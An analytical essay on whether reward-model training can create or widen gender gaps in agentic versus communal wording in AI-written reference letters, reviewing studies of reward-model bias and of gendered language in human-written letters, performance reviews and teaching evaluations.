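A small reward difference can have a large effect on the policy when β is low. In the one-word test described earlier, a Llama-based reward model scored "freedom" 0.11 points above "LOVE". With β at 1, the value Xiao and colleagues focus on in their experiments, that difference would multiply the odds of the policy choosing "freedom" over "LOVE" by 1.12, while with β at 0.1 it would triple them.

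As β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answer. Xiao and colleagues show that a policy trained with no penalty always gives that answer, even if people prefer it by only 51% to 49%. Under a uniform agentic preference, letters about women and men would converge on the same agentic style. In the second case in the table, an advantage of four units brings the agentic phrase to 93% of letters about men and 88% of letters about women. This narrows the gap to 5 points, but 12% of letters about women still lack the phrase, compared with 7% of letters about men.

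When the preference depends on gender, hard training can instead widen the gap. The policy that went from 50% for everyone to 54% and 46% reaches 82% and 18% if β is cut to a tenth of its value, and further cuts take it toward 100% and 0%. This happens because the reward favors different phrases for the two genders. If it favored the agentic phrase for both but slightly more for men, a gap would open at first and then close as both percentages approached 100%.

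Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that GRPO multiplies the old probabilities by a different function of the reward, so the odds ratio stays only roughly fixed, if that. For a choice between two phrases and very large groups, their analysis implies that the size of the reward advantage has no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation removes it. At a β of 0.04, the default in a popular training library when they wrote, starting rates of 20% and 12% would both end near 99.9%, and the odds ratio would fall from 1.83 to about 1.2. Real letters differ in much more than one phrase, and those other differences enlarge the standard deviation, so a slight preference for agentic wording would have far less effect.

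All these figures describe the optimum that training moves toward. Developers often stop training earlier, which leaves the policy somewhere between its starting point and that optimum.

### From one phrase to a whole letter

A reward model scores the letter as a whole, which could make the effect on each phrase much smaller than in the table. If a letter has ten places where the policy chooses between an agentic and a communal phrase, and a fully agentic letter scores one unit of β more than a fully communal one, each choice contributes a tenth of that difference. If the policy makes the choices independently, the chance of an agentic phrase rises only from 60% to about 62%, or from 50% to about 52%. But if the policy tends to write letters that are agentic or communal throughout, the share of agentic letters can still rise from 60% to 80%. The size of the effect therefore depends partly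 on how strongly agentic phrases cluster in the policy's letters, which the one-phrase model leaves out.

Phrases appear alongside other content, and Shapira and colleagues' result extends the one-phrase formula to complete texts. Training multiplies the odds that a letter contains an agentic phrase by the average of exp(*r*/β) over all possible letters with such a phrase, divided by the average over all those without one. Both averages weight each letter by its starting probability.

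This means that a gap can arise even if the reward model ignores gender. Suppose it gives a reward of β for an agentic phrase and β/2 for a concrete result, such as "cut waiting times by a third". Suppose also that the starting policy includes a concrete result in every letter that uses the agentic phrase about a man, and in no other letters. If half the letters about each gender contain the agentic phrase at the start, training raises the share to 82% for men and 73% for women. The example is extreme, but milder versions are plausible wherever a policy describes men's achievements in more detail than women's. Testing the reward model phrase by phrase would not reveal the problem, because it scores each phrase the same for both genders.

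Shapira and colleagues show that when β is small, rare answers with extremely high rewards can dominate their group's average and reverse the direction of the change. A reward model that usually prefers communal letters could still push the policy toward agentic ones if it gave its very highest scores to a few agentic letters.

The starting policy can also limit what the reward achieves. If it gives one of two answers almost no chance, the trained policy will still almost never produce that answer, even if the reward model rates both about equally. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. They had two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, write pairs of answers to the same requests, and found that the starting model often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length probably contributes, because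 an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If two letters have 300 tokens each and the first letter's tokens are on average 10% more probable, the first letter is more than a trillion times as probable as the second, and a reward advantage of one unit for the second hardly changes that.

Training can still change a policy's style. An agentic style covers an enormous number of different letters, and their combined share can be close to 50% even when any two of them have very different probabilities. Collapse is a danger when the style is rare. If only one in a thousand letters about women describes the candidate taking charge of something, an advantage of one unit raises that share to less than three in a thousand.

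Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with one that encourages varied answers. In the one-phrase model, this would remove the starting gap under a uniform preference, since the starting probabilities would no longer affect the result. When they tested a practical version on two models, without looking at gender, it brought the policy's preferences 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's.

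### Whether anyone has tested the whole chain

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a policy on a reward favoring agentic or communal wording and then compared the letters or evaluations it writes for women and men. Christian and colleagues trained reward models but no policy. Any inference from their results to reference letters therefore relies on theory and a few experiments that each test part of the connection.

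*Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (Mahesh, 2025) comes closest in subject matter. Mahesh trained Llama 3.1 8B on 750 preference pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy without a separate reward model. The preferred text in each pair described a worker in both agentic and communal words, as in "ambitious and caring", and the rejected text did not. When the trained model completed sentences such as "The nurse was", only about 4.5% of its sentences contained both kinds of word, and two-thirds contained neither. Llama 3.1 8B trained instead to imitate 750 balanced examples used both kinds of word 99.9% of the time.

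Mahesh's conclusion that preferences can rank sentences but cannot teach a model that it must include both traits seems too strong. Three other chat models that Mahesh prompted without any training almost never combined the two. If Llama 3.1 8B started out the same way, its odds of combining them could have multiplied many times and still been small. The imitation run also had a learning rate four times as high, and its examples were built from only 18 templates, which are easy to copy. The experiment does show that a preference for certain words may barely appear in what a policy writes. It doesn't compare women with men, because the sentences name only an occupation.

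Demir and colleagues tested whether reward training can create group differences in a policy that starts with few. They trained a small Qwen model on 10,000 conversations that mention no people, then ran GRPO on pairs of requests that differed only in gender or race. The answers became more helpful overall, but the model's yes-or-no decisions about people depended more on the group named, and its open-ended answers scored lower on keeping the same substance and tone across groups. This fits the prediction for a group-dependent preference, though the requests were general and the researchers did not measure agency.

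In one of their examples, a model asked about the role of a "female change management executive" said that women excel at the work because of better listening skills and "stronger empathy". Asked about a male executive, it said that gender doesn't matter and made no such claim about men. The researchers had trained this model with an extra penalty meant to keep the two answers alike. This single low-scoring pair illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

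There is also evidence from hiring recommendations. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) found that when preference labels were deliberately gender-biased, an ordinary reward model passed the bias on to the trained policy.

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had four successive versions of OLMo 3 7B write 9,600 short stories about women and men in 15 occupations. The developer publishes the model from each stage of training, so they could compare the base model with the versions after training on example answers, after DPO, and after a last stage that rewards answers a program can check. Stories about men became more varied in content, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations relative to the base model. For stories about women, the increase was 0.27 standard deviations after training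 on example answers and was no longer statistically significant after the later stages.

If that result is right, ordinary training can affect text about women and men quite differently, and an account that assumes one uniform preference is too simple. However, the base model could not yet follow instructions, so it received a different prompt, which may explain some of the difference between it and the later versions. The three later versions shared a prompt, so comparisons among them are more reliable. Gadhia and colleagues measured variety, sentiment and how favorably each story portrays its subject, but not agency. Because all four versions are public, another researcher could generate the same stories and score them for agentic and communal language.

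## Whether reward models score text differently when it concerns a woman or a man

A policy that starts out writing about women and men in the same way can still develop an agency gap if the reward for agentic wording depends on gender. Measuring that dependence takes four scores. A researcher needs an agentic and a communal version of the same letter, and must score both as answers to a request about a man and to the same request about a woman. Let *r* be the score, *m* and *w* the two requests, and *A* and *C* the two versions. The quantity of interest is

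$$D = [r(m,A) - r(m,C)] - [r(w,A) - r(w,C)]$$

Suppose the man's agentic letter scores 3.4 and his communal letter 3.1, while the woman's score 3.0 and 2.9. Agentic wording raises the score by 0.3 points for him and 0.1 for her, so *D* is 0.2. With β at 1, training would multiply the odds ratio between men and women by about 1.22. The man's letters also score higher overall, but that doesn't affect *D*.

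As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published this calculation for a reward model that scores text. Christian and colleagues varied the type of word, the question and the model, but not gender. Several other groups varied gender but didn't sort the wording into agentic and communal. Their results show that gender affects reward models' scores, and give some idea of how this might affect a letter.

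### The same answer under a male and a female request

Demir and colleagues tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen3. They wrote pairs of requests that differ only in gender, such as a question about mortgages that begins "As a man" or "As a woman", and kept the pairs where gender should make no difference to the answer. A small policy model generated 16 answers to each version. The reward model scored every answer twice, once with the male version and once with the female version. Since the answer stayed the same, any difference in score had to come from the request.

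The male version scored 0.236 points higher on average and won 73.8% of the comparisons. The win rate measures how consistent the lead was, not how large. The lead is also hard to interpret because reward models learn only from comparisons between answers to the same request, so their training doesn't determine how scores should compare across requests. But if the scores had only drifted between requests, they should have favored women about as often as men.

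The average combines a large difference for one group of answers with a small one for another. Answers that the policy had written for the male version scored 0.379 points higher under that version than under the female one. Answers that it had written for the female version also scored higher under the male version, but by only 0.088 points. These figures fit a lead of about 0.23 points for male requests, whatever the answer, plus a bonus of about 0.15 points for any answer paired with the gender it was written for, so that the two add up for answers written for men and partly cancel for answers written for women.

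Only the bonus affects training, because the constant lead cancels when GRPO compares answers to the same request. A lead of 0.15 points corresponds to about a 54% chance that a judge would prefer the answer. This preference is small, roughly the size of the one in the previous section's invented gender-dependent example, which moved equal starting rates to 54% and 46%. Its effect under GRPO depends on how widely the 16 scores vary, because the algorithm divides by their standard deviation.

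The bonus rewards whatever distinguishes the policy's answers to men from its answers to women. If the policy writes to women in a more communal way, the bonus makes that style more likely for women and less likely for men. If it more often tells women to see a doctor, the bonus reinforces that difference instead. Demir and colleagues did not measure which differences earned the bonus, so their test shows a preference that depends on gender but does not show that the preference concerns agency or communion.

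*Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that text written by language models to persuade women was more communal, emotional and polite, while text aimed at men was more direct and agentic. A reward model that gave higher scores to text with these differences would strengthen the pattern in any policy that already had it. This connection is an inference from two separate studies of different models. Both studies concern text addressed to someone, whereas a reference letter describes someone to a third person.

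Letters also fall outside the scoring test because Demir and colleagues kept only answers with no gendered words, such as "she", "his" or "mother", so that the reward model scored exactly the same text both times. Advice addressed to "you" passes this filter, and so could a health answer that mentions pregnancy without using any of the listed words. It would be reasonable to score that answer higher for a woman. About half of the requests where group membership should not matter came from a collection of health questions, so some of the bonus may be harmless.

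### How ordinary training widened the differences

If the bonus affects training, a policy that treats women and men alike should start to treat them differently. The GRPO run from the previous section tests this because its starting policy learned to follow instructions only from conversations that did not mention people, so it had little chance to pick up group differences at that stage. The Skywork model supplied the reward for 1,000 steps on the paired requests.

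The answers became more helpful, as measured by average reward on separate requests that mention no people. That reward came from the same reward model used to train the policy. Yes-or-no decisions across 70 scenarios, such as whether to approve a loan, came to depend more on race or gender.

Three language models also rated whether each open-ended answer's substance, tone and assumptions about the person's capability would stay the same if the group changed, and whether the answer made unsolicited remarks about the group. Scores fell on all four criteria. Agreement among the models' ratings was only modest after correction for chance, so single ratings are unreliable, though averaging over many answers reduces the noise.

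A further comparison links these changes to the reward, showing that the policy had learned to give each gender the answers that the reward model scored higher for that gender. The researchers took the policy's answers to the male version of each request, replaced the gendered words with female ones, and scored them under the female version alongside the answers written for it. Before training, the two sets of answers scored almost the same. After training, the answers written for women scored higher under the female version, and those written for men scored higher under the male version. Because a program swapped the pronouns, this comparison could include text containing "she" or "he", which makes it more relevant to letters than the original scoring test.

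Some of the trained policy's answers follow stereotypes. When asked for an assignment on visualizing political data, it recommended one for a male student because the assignment "aligns with STEM/tech career readiness". For a female student, its answer described the assignment as a good opportunity to show "creativity and problem-solving". Career readiness sounds more agentic than creativity, but problem-solving implies competence, and the researchers selected the pair as an illustration.

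Of the rating criteria, assumed capability is the closest to agency. Judges used it to look for differences in how capable and independent the answer implies the person is. In a second set of training runs, which mixed in requests where gender properly matters, this score stayed near its maximum even under ordinary GRPO, while substance, tone and unsolicited remarks changed. A policy may therefore write quite differently to women and men without treating women as less capable.

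The reward model's bonus and the base model's associations probably both contributed to the stereotypes. Fine-tuning on conversations without people does not erase what Qwen learned about women and men in pretraining, and GRPO can bring those associations back by rewarding longer, more specific answers, which have more room for them. These results therefore don't show that the reward model supplied the stereotypes.

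*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), by contrast, compared four OpenAI models before and after reinforcement learning and found fewer harmful gender stereotypes afterward in every task selected for the comparison. The different starting points may explain much of the disagreement. OpenAI's models had not been through fine-tuning designed to exclude people, so they probably had more stereotypes to remove, while Demir and colleagues began with a policy that had little room to improve. The studies also used different measures, and a change in tone can make two answers unequal without being a harmful stereotype.

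The choice of test can reverse the conclusion about a single model. On BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark for social bias, the policy that Demir and colleagues trained with ordinary GRPO showed less bias after training than before, so BBQ alone would suggest that training had helped.

### Stereotypes and pronouns

A single reward model could be an exception, so it helps that Ghazaryan and Dönmez evaluated 27 models. Sixteen were dedicated reward models, and most of the others were policies whose training implies a reward. To test for stereotypes, they used StereoSet, a benchmark that pairs a short description of someone with a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an irrelevant continuation. An invented item of this type might begin "My sister has a new job" and continue with "She looks after everyone there" or "She gives orders to everyone there".

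Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred the stereotypical sentence on gender items, and none significantly preferred the anti-stereotypical one. The counts for occupational stereotypes were the same. The five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied most closely preferred the stereotypical sentence on 52% to 67% of gender items. Four of those five preferred anti-stereotypical sentences about race, so a single score for all stereotypes was near zero and hid the preference on gender.

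Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, likewise found stereotypes in seven older reward models, although the models differed in which stereotypes they showed.

The preference on gender items is relevant to agency and communion but does not measure *D*. A stereotype about women can concern communion, as in the invented example, or appearance, hobbies or technical ability, and Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not separate these. The test also does not present the same two sentences after a description of a man. A reward model that scored communal sentences higher regardless of gender would favor the stereotype when an item is about a woman and the other sentence when it is about a man. If more items were about women than about men, this uniform preference would look like a preference for stereotypes.

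InternLM2-7B showed the weakest gender stereotype of the five models, but it was also the only one that usually ranked the irrelevant sentence above the stereotypical one. When the researchers added an explicit instruction to continue the text, it no longer did this and behaved much like the other four. A reward model can therefore get a low stereotype score because its rankings depend little on context under a particular prompt, not because it is fair.

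Ghazaryan and Dönmez also used WinoGender, which changes only the pronoun in sentences such as "The technician told the customer that she could pay with cash". Six of the 16 reward models favored male pronouns, four favored female ones and six showed no clear preference. Skywork's reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored the male version higher 73% of the time, while Eurus-RM-7B scored the female version higher 65% of the time.

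These preferences are also hard to predict from the base model. Two reward models built on Gemma 2, the family that ranked communal words higher in the one-word test, chose male pronouns 63% and 72% of the time. Models with Llama 3 or 3.1 in their names ranged from Skywork's 73% for male pronouns to a nearly even split. INF-ORM-70B shares Skywork's Llama 3.1 base and was trained on preference data derived from Skywork's, but it chose male pronouns only 53% of the time. Ghazaryan and Dönmez conclude that pronoun preferences depend largely on the individual training run.

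Part of the variation is noise. Adding an instruction to complete the sentence cut the Skywork model's preference for male pronouns from 73% to 61%. Scoring the same sentences in batches of a different size changed between 2% and 20% of the WinoGender choices, so small differences between models mean little. The gender results on StereoSet were more stable, and those that differed clearly from zero kept their direction under a new instruction.

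A reward model's preference for one pronoun would matter little in a letter about a named woman. Every plausible response uses "she", so a penalty for "she" lowers all the scores by a similar amount and mostly cancels out when responses are compared. The preference would matter more when the request doesn't specify a technician's gender and the policy has to choose between "he" and "she".

Gadhia and colleagues found that the effect of ordinary training depends on whether the request gives the character's gender. When it did, training OLMo 3 from the base model to the final version raised the positivity of stories about women, relative to stories about men, by 0.40 standard deviations. When the model assumed the gender itself, training lowered this relative positivity by 0.41 standard deviations. Tests that leave gender open are therefore a poor guide to letters, where the request nearly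 always specifies the person's gender.

Choosing a highly ranked reward model does not protect against gender bias. Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared performance on RewardBench with results on their own tests for the 24 models that had published scores. Higher-ranked models tended to make better judgments about safety and morality and to show fewer racial and religious stereotypes, but rank had almost no relation to the strength of pronoun preferences (a rank correlation of −0.09). Among the 13 dedicated reward models, the correlation with gender stereotypes was also negligible (0.18). Across all 24 models it was −0.37, which would mean that better-ranked models were more stereotypical, but that trend came from mixing two types of model.

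The two gender tests also give conflicting results about which models are biased. ArmoRM-8B had the most even pronoun scores of the five closely studied models but also the strongest preference for gender stereotypes. To learn how a reward model scores letters about women, a developer would have to test it on letters.

### When an answer states its writer's gender

Gender can appear in the answer a reward model scores as well as in the request. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on public preference data, then added "I am a woman." or "I am a man." to the start of answers. They trained one model, built on Llama 2 7B, on legal advice from Reddit, using upvotes to determine which of two comments people preferred. It scored an answer that began "I am a woman." higher than the same answer without the sentence 98.8% of the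 time, and higher than the same answer beginning "I am a man." about 90% of the time.

Those percentages are so large partly because the texts were otherwise identical and the reward model read them side by side, so even a tiny preference can decide nearly every comparison. The researchers' other test gives a better idea of the preference's size because the answers also differed in quality. The reward model normally agreed with Reddit users about which of two answers was better 79% of the time. Adding "I am a woman." to the worse answer reduced that agreement by 18 percentage points. On questions about human resources, adding the female sentence to the worse answer and the male sentence to the better one reduced agreement to 47%, slightly below chance.

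The direction depended on the preference data. Reward models trained on any of the four Reddit collections favored the female sentence over both the male sentence and no sentence. Those trained on Anthropic's preference data, where a language model wrote the answers, preferred answers with neither sentence. Kumar and colleagues suggest that stating a gender looks unnatural in a machine's answer. The models trained on Reddit data usually scored even "I am a man." above no sentence, perhaps because commenters who speak from personal experience earn more upvotes there.

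The base models had their own preferences, but training on the Reddit data largely replaced them with a common pattern, even though each Reddit collection held only around 10,000 comparisons. In the one-word test, by contrast, the difference between Llama and Gemma survived training on much more data. New data evidently changes some preferences much faster than others, so the persistence of a preference for "freedom" or "love" is weak evidence of how long a preference involving gender would last.

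In a reference letter, "I am a woman." would describe the referee rather than the candidate, and a reward model that favored female referees might not treat female candidates any differently. Kumar and colleagues also kept the rest of the answer fixed, so they did not vary how agentic or communal it was.

A preference for writers of one gender may depend on how the text reveals their gender. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) had general-purpose language models judge texts with gendered author labels. The labels shifted verdicts by only about −6% to +4%, with no consistent direction. However, these judges were not reward models trained on Reddit votes, and a label is easier to ignore than an opening sentence that reveals the writer's gender.

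### Wording crossed with gender

The closest published test of agentic and communal words across genders uses pictures. Image reward models score how good a picture is or how well it fits a description, and developers use them to improve image generators. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) had five of these reward models score matched pictures of women and men against descriptions such as "a photo of a confident person". The adjectives included "powerful" and "competitive" for high agency, "meek" and "passive" for low agency, and "friendly" and "sincere" for communion.

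On average, job titles produced 27.4 of the 30 largest gender differences. The reward models generally scored men higher for jobs held mostly by men and women higher for jobs held mostly by women. But they also scored men higher for a substantial number of jobs held mostly by women, while the reverse did not happen. If reward models for text behaved similarly, the effect of gender on a letter's score could depend heavily on whether the candidate was a nurse or an engineer.

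Among the adjectives, some of the largest differences came from words for low agency, such as "meek" and "dominated", especially in pictures of people at work. Abdel Magid and colleagues do not single out "confident" or "friendly" in the same way. This suggests that a test of letters should include words for low agency as well as high agency. However, the differences are ranked only by size, so the ranking does not show whether "meek" fits women better or worse. A score for how well a description fits a picture also does not measure whether it is good to describe someone that way.

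The closest experiment on text studied language models acting as recruiters. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the wording of a job posting and the gender of the candidate. On a scale from 1 to 10, the models recommended women 0.82 points less strongly for postings with agentic wording than for those with communal wording. For men, the drop was 0.26 points and not statistically significant. The difference between the two drops, 0.56 points, is the counterpart of *D*. A significant drop for women and a nonsignificant one for men do not by themselves establish that this difference is real.

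The agentic words in this experiment described the job, so a reward model with the same sensitivity could still respond differently to such words in a letter. An agentic posting might lower a woman's rating by making her seem a worse fit for the job, while an agentic sentence in her own letter might raise it by making her seem a better fit.

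## Gendered wording in letters and evaluations written by people

An agency gap in a model's letters is easier to judge when compared with the gap in letters that people write. If professors already describe women as kind and men as ambitious, using a model that has learned the same pattern from people may change little, but if they mostly don't, the model creates a new problem. Researchers have compared human-written letters for women and men for decades, and their results are much less consistent than the usual summary that writers call women warm and men confident.

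### The studies behind the concern

*Exploring the color of glass* (Trix and Psenka, 2003) analyzed 312 letters for people hired by a large American medical school between 1992 and 1995. Of these, 222 were for men, 89 for women and one for a couple. Men wrote 85% of the letters.

Some of Trix and Psenka's word comparisons come close to measuring agency and communion, although that was not their aim. "Accomplishment" or "achievement" appeared in 13% of letters for men and 3% of letters for women, an odds ratio of about 4.8. Praise for compassion or for relating well to patients and staff appeared in 4% of letters for men and 16% for women, an odds ratio of about 0.2. Both figures probably exaggerate the difference, because the researchers seem to have picked these words after noticing that they differed in the same letters.

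The letters also differed in how strongly they supported the candidate. Trix and Psenka expected a letter to explain how the writer knew the applicant, give some details of the applicant's record, and evaluate it. They called a letter that lacked any of these a "letter of minimal assurance", and classed 15% of the letters for women and 6% of those for men this way. One described a psychiatrist as "knowledgeable, pleasant, and easy to get along with" without mentioning anything she had done. "Doubt raisers", such as the remark that a woman needed only "a minimum amount of supervision", appeared in 24% of the letters for women and 12% of those for men.

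About half the letters for each gender mentioned research. Among those that did, 62% of the letters for men and 35% of the letters for women mentioned it more than once. A count of agentic and communal words would miss most of these differences.

However, Trix and Psenka did not adjust for the applicants' qualifications, and they acknowledge that the women may have done less research. The school released only letters about people it had hired, so the sample leaves out anyone rejected because of their letters. The numbers are also small, since 15% of 89 letters is about 13.

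In *Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia* (2009), Madera, Hebl and Martin measured agency and communion directly in 624 letters for 194 applicants to a university psychology department from 1998 to 2006. All of the applicants were seeking junior faculty positions in psychology, but some later papers wrongly describe this as a study of medical residency matching, and Stark (2010) wrote in a Rice University press release that the differences in the letters may keep women from getting jobs in "academia and medicine".

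Madera and colleagues found that letter writers used more communal adjectives, such as "caring" and "tactful", for women and more agentic adjectives, such as "ambitious" and "independent", for men. Each difference was about a third of a standard deviation, or roughly one word in a thousand. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for publications, honors, teaching experience and several other measures. They found no overall difference on a broader index of words about achievement, thought and action.

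Three people who did not know the hypotheses also rated how agentic and communal each applicant sounded. Their ratings correlated with the word counts at only 0.12 to 0.19, so the counts explain at most about 4% of the variation in readers' impressions. A one-word gap in the counts could therefore accompany a large difference in impressions, or none.

### Communal wording and hiring judgments

Madera and colleagues then tested whether the wording was linked to hiring judgments. They removed names and genders from the letters and had six psychology professors rate each applicant's hireability from 1 to 9. Applicants whose letters used more communal language got lower ratings. Neither agentic language nor the applicant's gender made a significant difference.

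Letters about women used more communal wording, and letters with more of that wording were rated lower. Together, these two findings imply a disadvantage for women of about 0.2 points on the nine-point scale. But the professors did not rate women significantly lower overall. Either something else in the women's letters made up for the communal wording, or the disadvantage was too small to detect.

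This evidence is weaker than an experiment's because the researchers did not change the wording of any letter. Applicants with fewer publications tended to have letters with more communal language, perhaps because a writer with little research to discuss writes about the applicant's kindness instead. Madera and colleagues adjusted for the number of publications but not for their quality.

As with the feedback on medical students, the communal score may reflect subject matter. Half of it came from an index of words about other people, including "colleagues", "children" and "family". Letters for women contained more words like "child" and "mother", which one would expect in a letter for a developmental psychologist. Adjusting for the position each person applied for removes only part of this effect.

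The result, if right, suggests that avoiding communal language might help applicants to a research-oriented psychology department, men as well as women. It gives little reason to expect that more agentic language would help. The ratings reflect six people's reactions to letters and may not match real hiring decisions.

### Letters with little or no gap

*A Linguistic Comparison of Letters of Recommendation* (Schmader, Whitehead and Wysocki, 2007) found more similarities than differences between letters for women and men in a sample of 886 letters for chemistry and biochemistry applicants, although only 42 of the 277 applicants were women.

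The most direct challenge to Madera and colleagues' result came from *Assessing Gender Bias in Particle Physics and Social Science Recommendations* (2022), in which Bernstein, Macy and colleagues analyzed 2,206 letters from 2011 to 2017. About half were for particle physics jobs at Fermilab, a US national laboratory, and the rest were for psychology and sociology jobs at Cornell University. They expected more bias in physics, where about 15% of faculty are women. But letter writers in both groups described women as no more communal and no less agentic than men. Physicists even called women "brilliant" in nearly three times as many letters as men.

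Bernstein and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have mistaken an effect of the writer's gender for an effect of the applicant's. In the social science letters they studied, women used more communal words than men did, but used them equally for male and female applicants. Women wrote 51% of the letters for women and 32% of the letters for men. Letters for women could therefore look more communal even if every writer treated applicants equally.

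The writer's gender is a real confounder, but its effect is too small to explain the earlier result. The share of communal words was 0.09 percentage points higher in letters written by women. Multiplying that by the 19-point difference in the share of letters women wrote gives a gap of about 0.02 percentage points, or one word in every six 1,000-word letters. Madera and colleagues found a gap several times larger in 2009, and their analysis included the writer's gender.

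In *Linguistic Analysis of Racial and Gender Biases in Letters of Recommendation* (2026), Rana, Malerba and Shanker also found no overall gender difference in 431 letters for applicants to a neurology residency in New York. They conclude that such letters remain appropriate for selecting residents, which seems somewhat too confident for a sample of this size. They ran 16 tests and lowered the significance threshold to 0.003 to avoid false alarms, which also makes real differences easier to miss. They would have missed a gap as large as the one in the 2009 psychology letters more than a third of the time, by a standard power calculation.

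Their one significant result was that full professors used more gendered words, such as "gentleman", in letters for men. This result came from splitting the letters by the writer's rank, which added dozens of tests that the stricter threshold did not account for, so it could easily be due to chance.

In *Gender Bias in Letters of Recommendation for Cardiothoracic Surgery Applicants* (2023), Feldman, Papageorge and colleagues found gender differences across 1,707 letters, many of which run against the stereotype. Writers mentioned leadership more often for women, and humility and honesty more often for men. "Compassion" and "sympathetic" appeared more often in letters for women, but so did "mastery" and "ability". Overall scores for agency and communion were about the same for both genders.

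Some of these differences are probably due to chance. Feldman and colleagues compared 30 themes separately for male and female writers and did not correct for the number of tests. With 60 comparisons, chance alone would produce about three significant results, and they found seven. Letters for women were also probably longer than letters for men, although they report the reverse (518 words for men and 492 for women). Three-quarters of the letters were for men, so the overall average they give, 498 words, is only possible if those two figures are swapped.

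### Hardworking women and brilliant men

In economics, the clearest gender difference is in wording about effort. Eberhardt, Facchini and Rueda (2023), in *Gender Differences in Reference Letters*, analyzed 11,846 letters for 3,721 applicants to entry-level jobs at a British university. They counted words in six categories in the last 200 words of each letter, where the writer sums up the applicant. To check the categories, they had 195 academic economists sort samples of the words.

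In the economists' letters, writers used more "grindstone" words, such as "hardworking" and "diligent", for women than for men. Trix and Psenka, who coined the label, had found such words in 34% of letters for women and 23% of letters for men. The economists' letters also had fewer research terms for women, a difference that came entirely from male writers. Praise for ability was slightly less common for women, but not significantly so in the main analysis. Superlatives such as "excellent" were about equally common for both.

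The gap in grindstone words was only 0.05 to 0.06 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen letter for a woman would score higher than one for a man about 52% of the time. A difference this small would be almost impossible to detect in 431 letters. But the gap persisted when the researchers compared applicants from the same university. It also persisted when they compared letters that the same person had written for women and men, so differences in how generous writers are do not explain it.

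In *Women in Economics*, Baltrunaite, Casarico and Rizzica similarly found that people writing letters for economics and finance graduates more often called men brilliant and women hardworking. Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *How Tinted Are Your Glasses?*, also report fewer "ability" letters and more "grindstone" letters for women, but their team includes Eberhardt, Facchini and Rueda, so the result is not fully independent confirmation.

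Praising someone as hardworking may hurt them if readers take it as a sign that they lack talent. Eberhardt and colleagues found that women whose letters emphasized hard work tended to get jobs at less prestigious universities, while men with such letters did not. This is a correlation, and weaker applicants may have received more of this praise, but that explanation is less complete because the pattern did not appear for men.

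The difference between effort and ability doesn't match the difference between agency and communion neatly. Hard work serves individual goals, and the BERTAgent classifier described earlier gives "hard working individual" a clearly positive agency score. A policy that called women hardworking and men brilliant could therefore appear to have no agency gap, or even one that favors women. *Gender stereotypes, language and performance* (Della Giusta, Jaworska and colleagues, 2026) reports that Baltrunaite and colleagues found slightly more emphasis on assertiveness for women in the economics letters, but the difference was no longer significant once they adjusted for the applicants' characteristics.

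### Performance reviews and teaching evaluations

Performance reviews often come with a numerical rating, so researchers can study both what managers write and how the wording relates to the rating. *Inside the Black Box of Organizational Life* (Correll, Weisshaar and colleagues, 2020) does this for a Fortune 500 technology company. It uses "viewing" for differences in how managers describe women and men, and "valuing" for differences in how the same description relates to women's and men's ratings.

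Suppose managers write that an employee "takes charge" in 30% of men's reviews and 30% of women's, so there is no viewing difference for this phrase. Suppose also that 30% of men with the phrase get the top rating, compared with 20% of men without it and 20% of women with or without it. The phrase would then raise the share of men with the top rating by three percentage points, to 23%, while the share of women would stay at 20%.

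The real reviews showed this kind of difference, since taking charge was associated with the highest ratings for men but not for women. Differences in how managers viewed women and men were more mixed. Managers were equally likely to credit both with technical ability, but they more often saw women as too aggressive and men as too soft. A word count would score "too aggressive" as agentic, so criticizing a woman for her assertiveness would make her review look less stereotyped.

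Managers also described women as communal more often, but such descriptions did not lead to top ratings for either gender, as Correll told Nittle (2021) for *The Language of Gender Bias in Performance Reviews*. Replacing communal praise with agentic praise would therefore not necessarily help women at this company. The study covers a single firm and tested 88 features of language, so four or five could differ by chance at the usual 5% threshold. It also can't show that the wording caused the ratings, which would take experiments like those testing penalties for assertive women.

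Della Giusta and colleagues found the opposite relationship at an international services company, where agentic descriptions were more strongly associated with better ratings for women than for men. They studied 1,054 written evaluations of 164 assistant directors. Linguists coded the language by hand to account for context and for how people at the company used particular words.

The conflict with Correll and colleagues' findings may reflect differences between the two workplaces. The services company explicitly valued both agentic and communal behavior, and 54% of its female assistant directors received the higher of the two ratings given that year, compared with 50.5% of the men. "Taking charge" is also only one kind of agentic behavior. The sample included only 53 women, so the result needs confirmation before anyone concludes that agentic wording helps women more in general.

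In *Examining Gender-Based Differences in Quantitative Ratings and Narrative Comments in Faculty Assessments* (2025), Hane, Lee and colleagues analyzed 2,164 assessments that trainee doctors wrote about their teachers. Comments about women contained 17% fewer words from a combined category of agency and ability. Comments averaged about one such word each, so the gap is roughly one word in every six comments. There was no overall difference in communal words.

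The word list makes this gap hard to interpret. The agency and ability category includes "operate", "surgical skill" and "teach procedure", which trainees would use more often about surgeons. If more of the men were surgeons, the gap could partly reflect specialty, because the main analysis did not adjust for department. The communal category also includes "belittle" and "judgmental", which do not describe warmth.

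Communal words correlated with higher ratings of teaching effectiveness for both women (0.22) and men (0.23). The psychology professors in Madera and colleagues' study, by contrast, responded negatively to communal language. Whether communal wording is a disadvantage depends on the role, since trainees want a supportive teacher while a research department wants a productive researcher.

Hane and colleagues also cite meta-analyses that found bias against women instructors in several types of study. These support a general concern about teaching evaluations, but biased ratings don't show that evaluators use different agentic or communal words for women and men.

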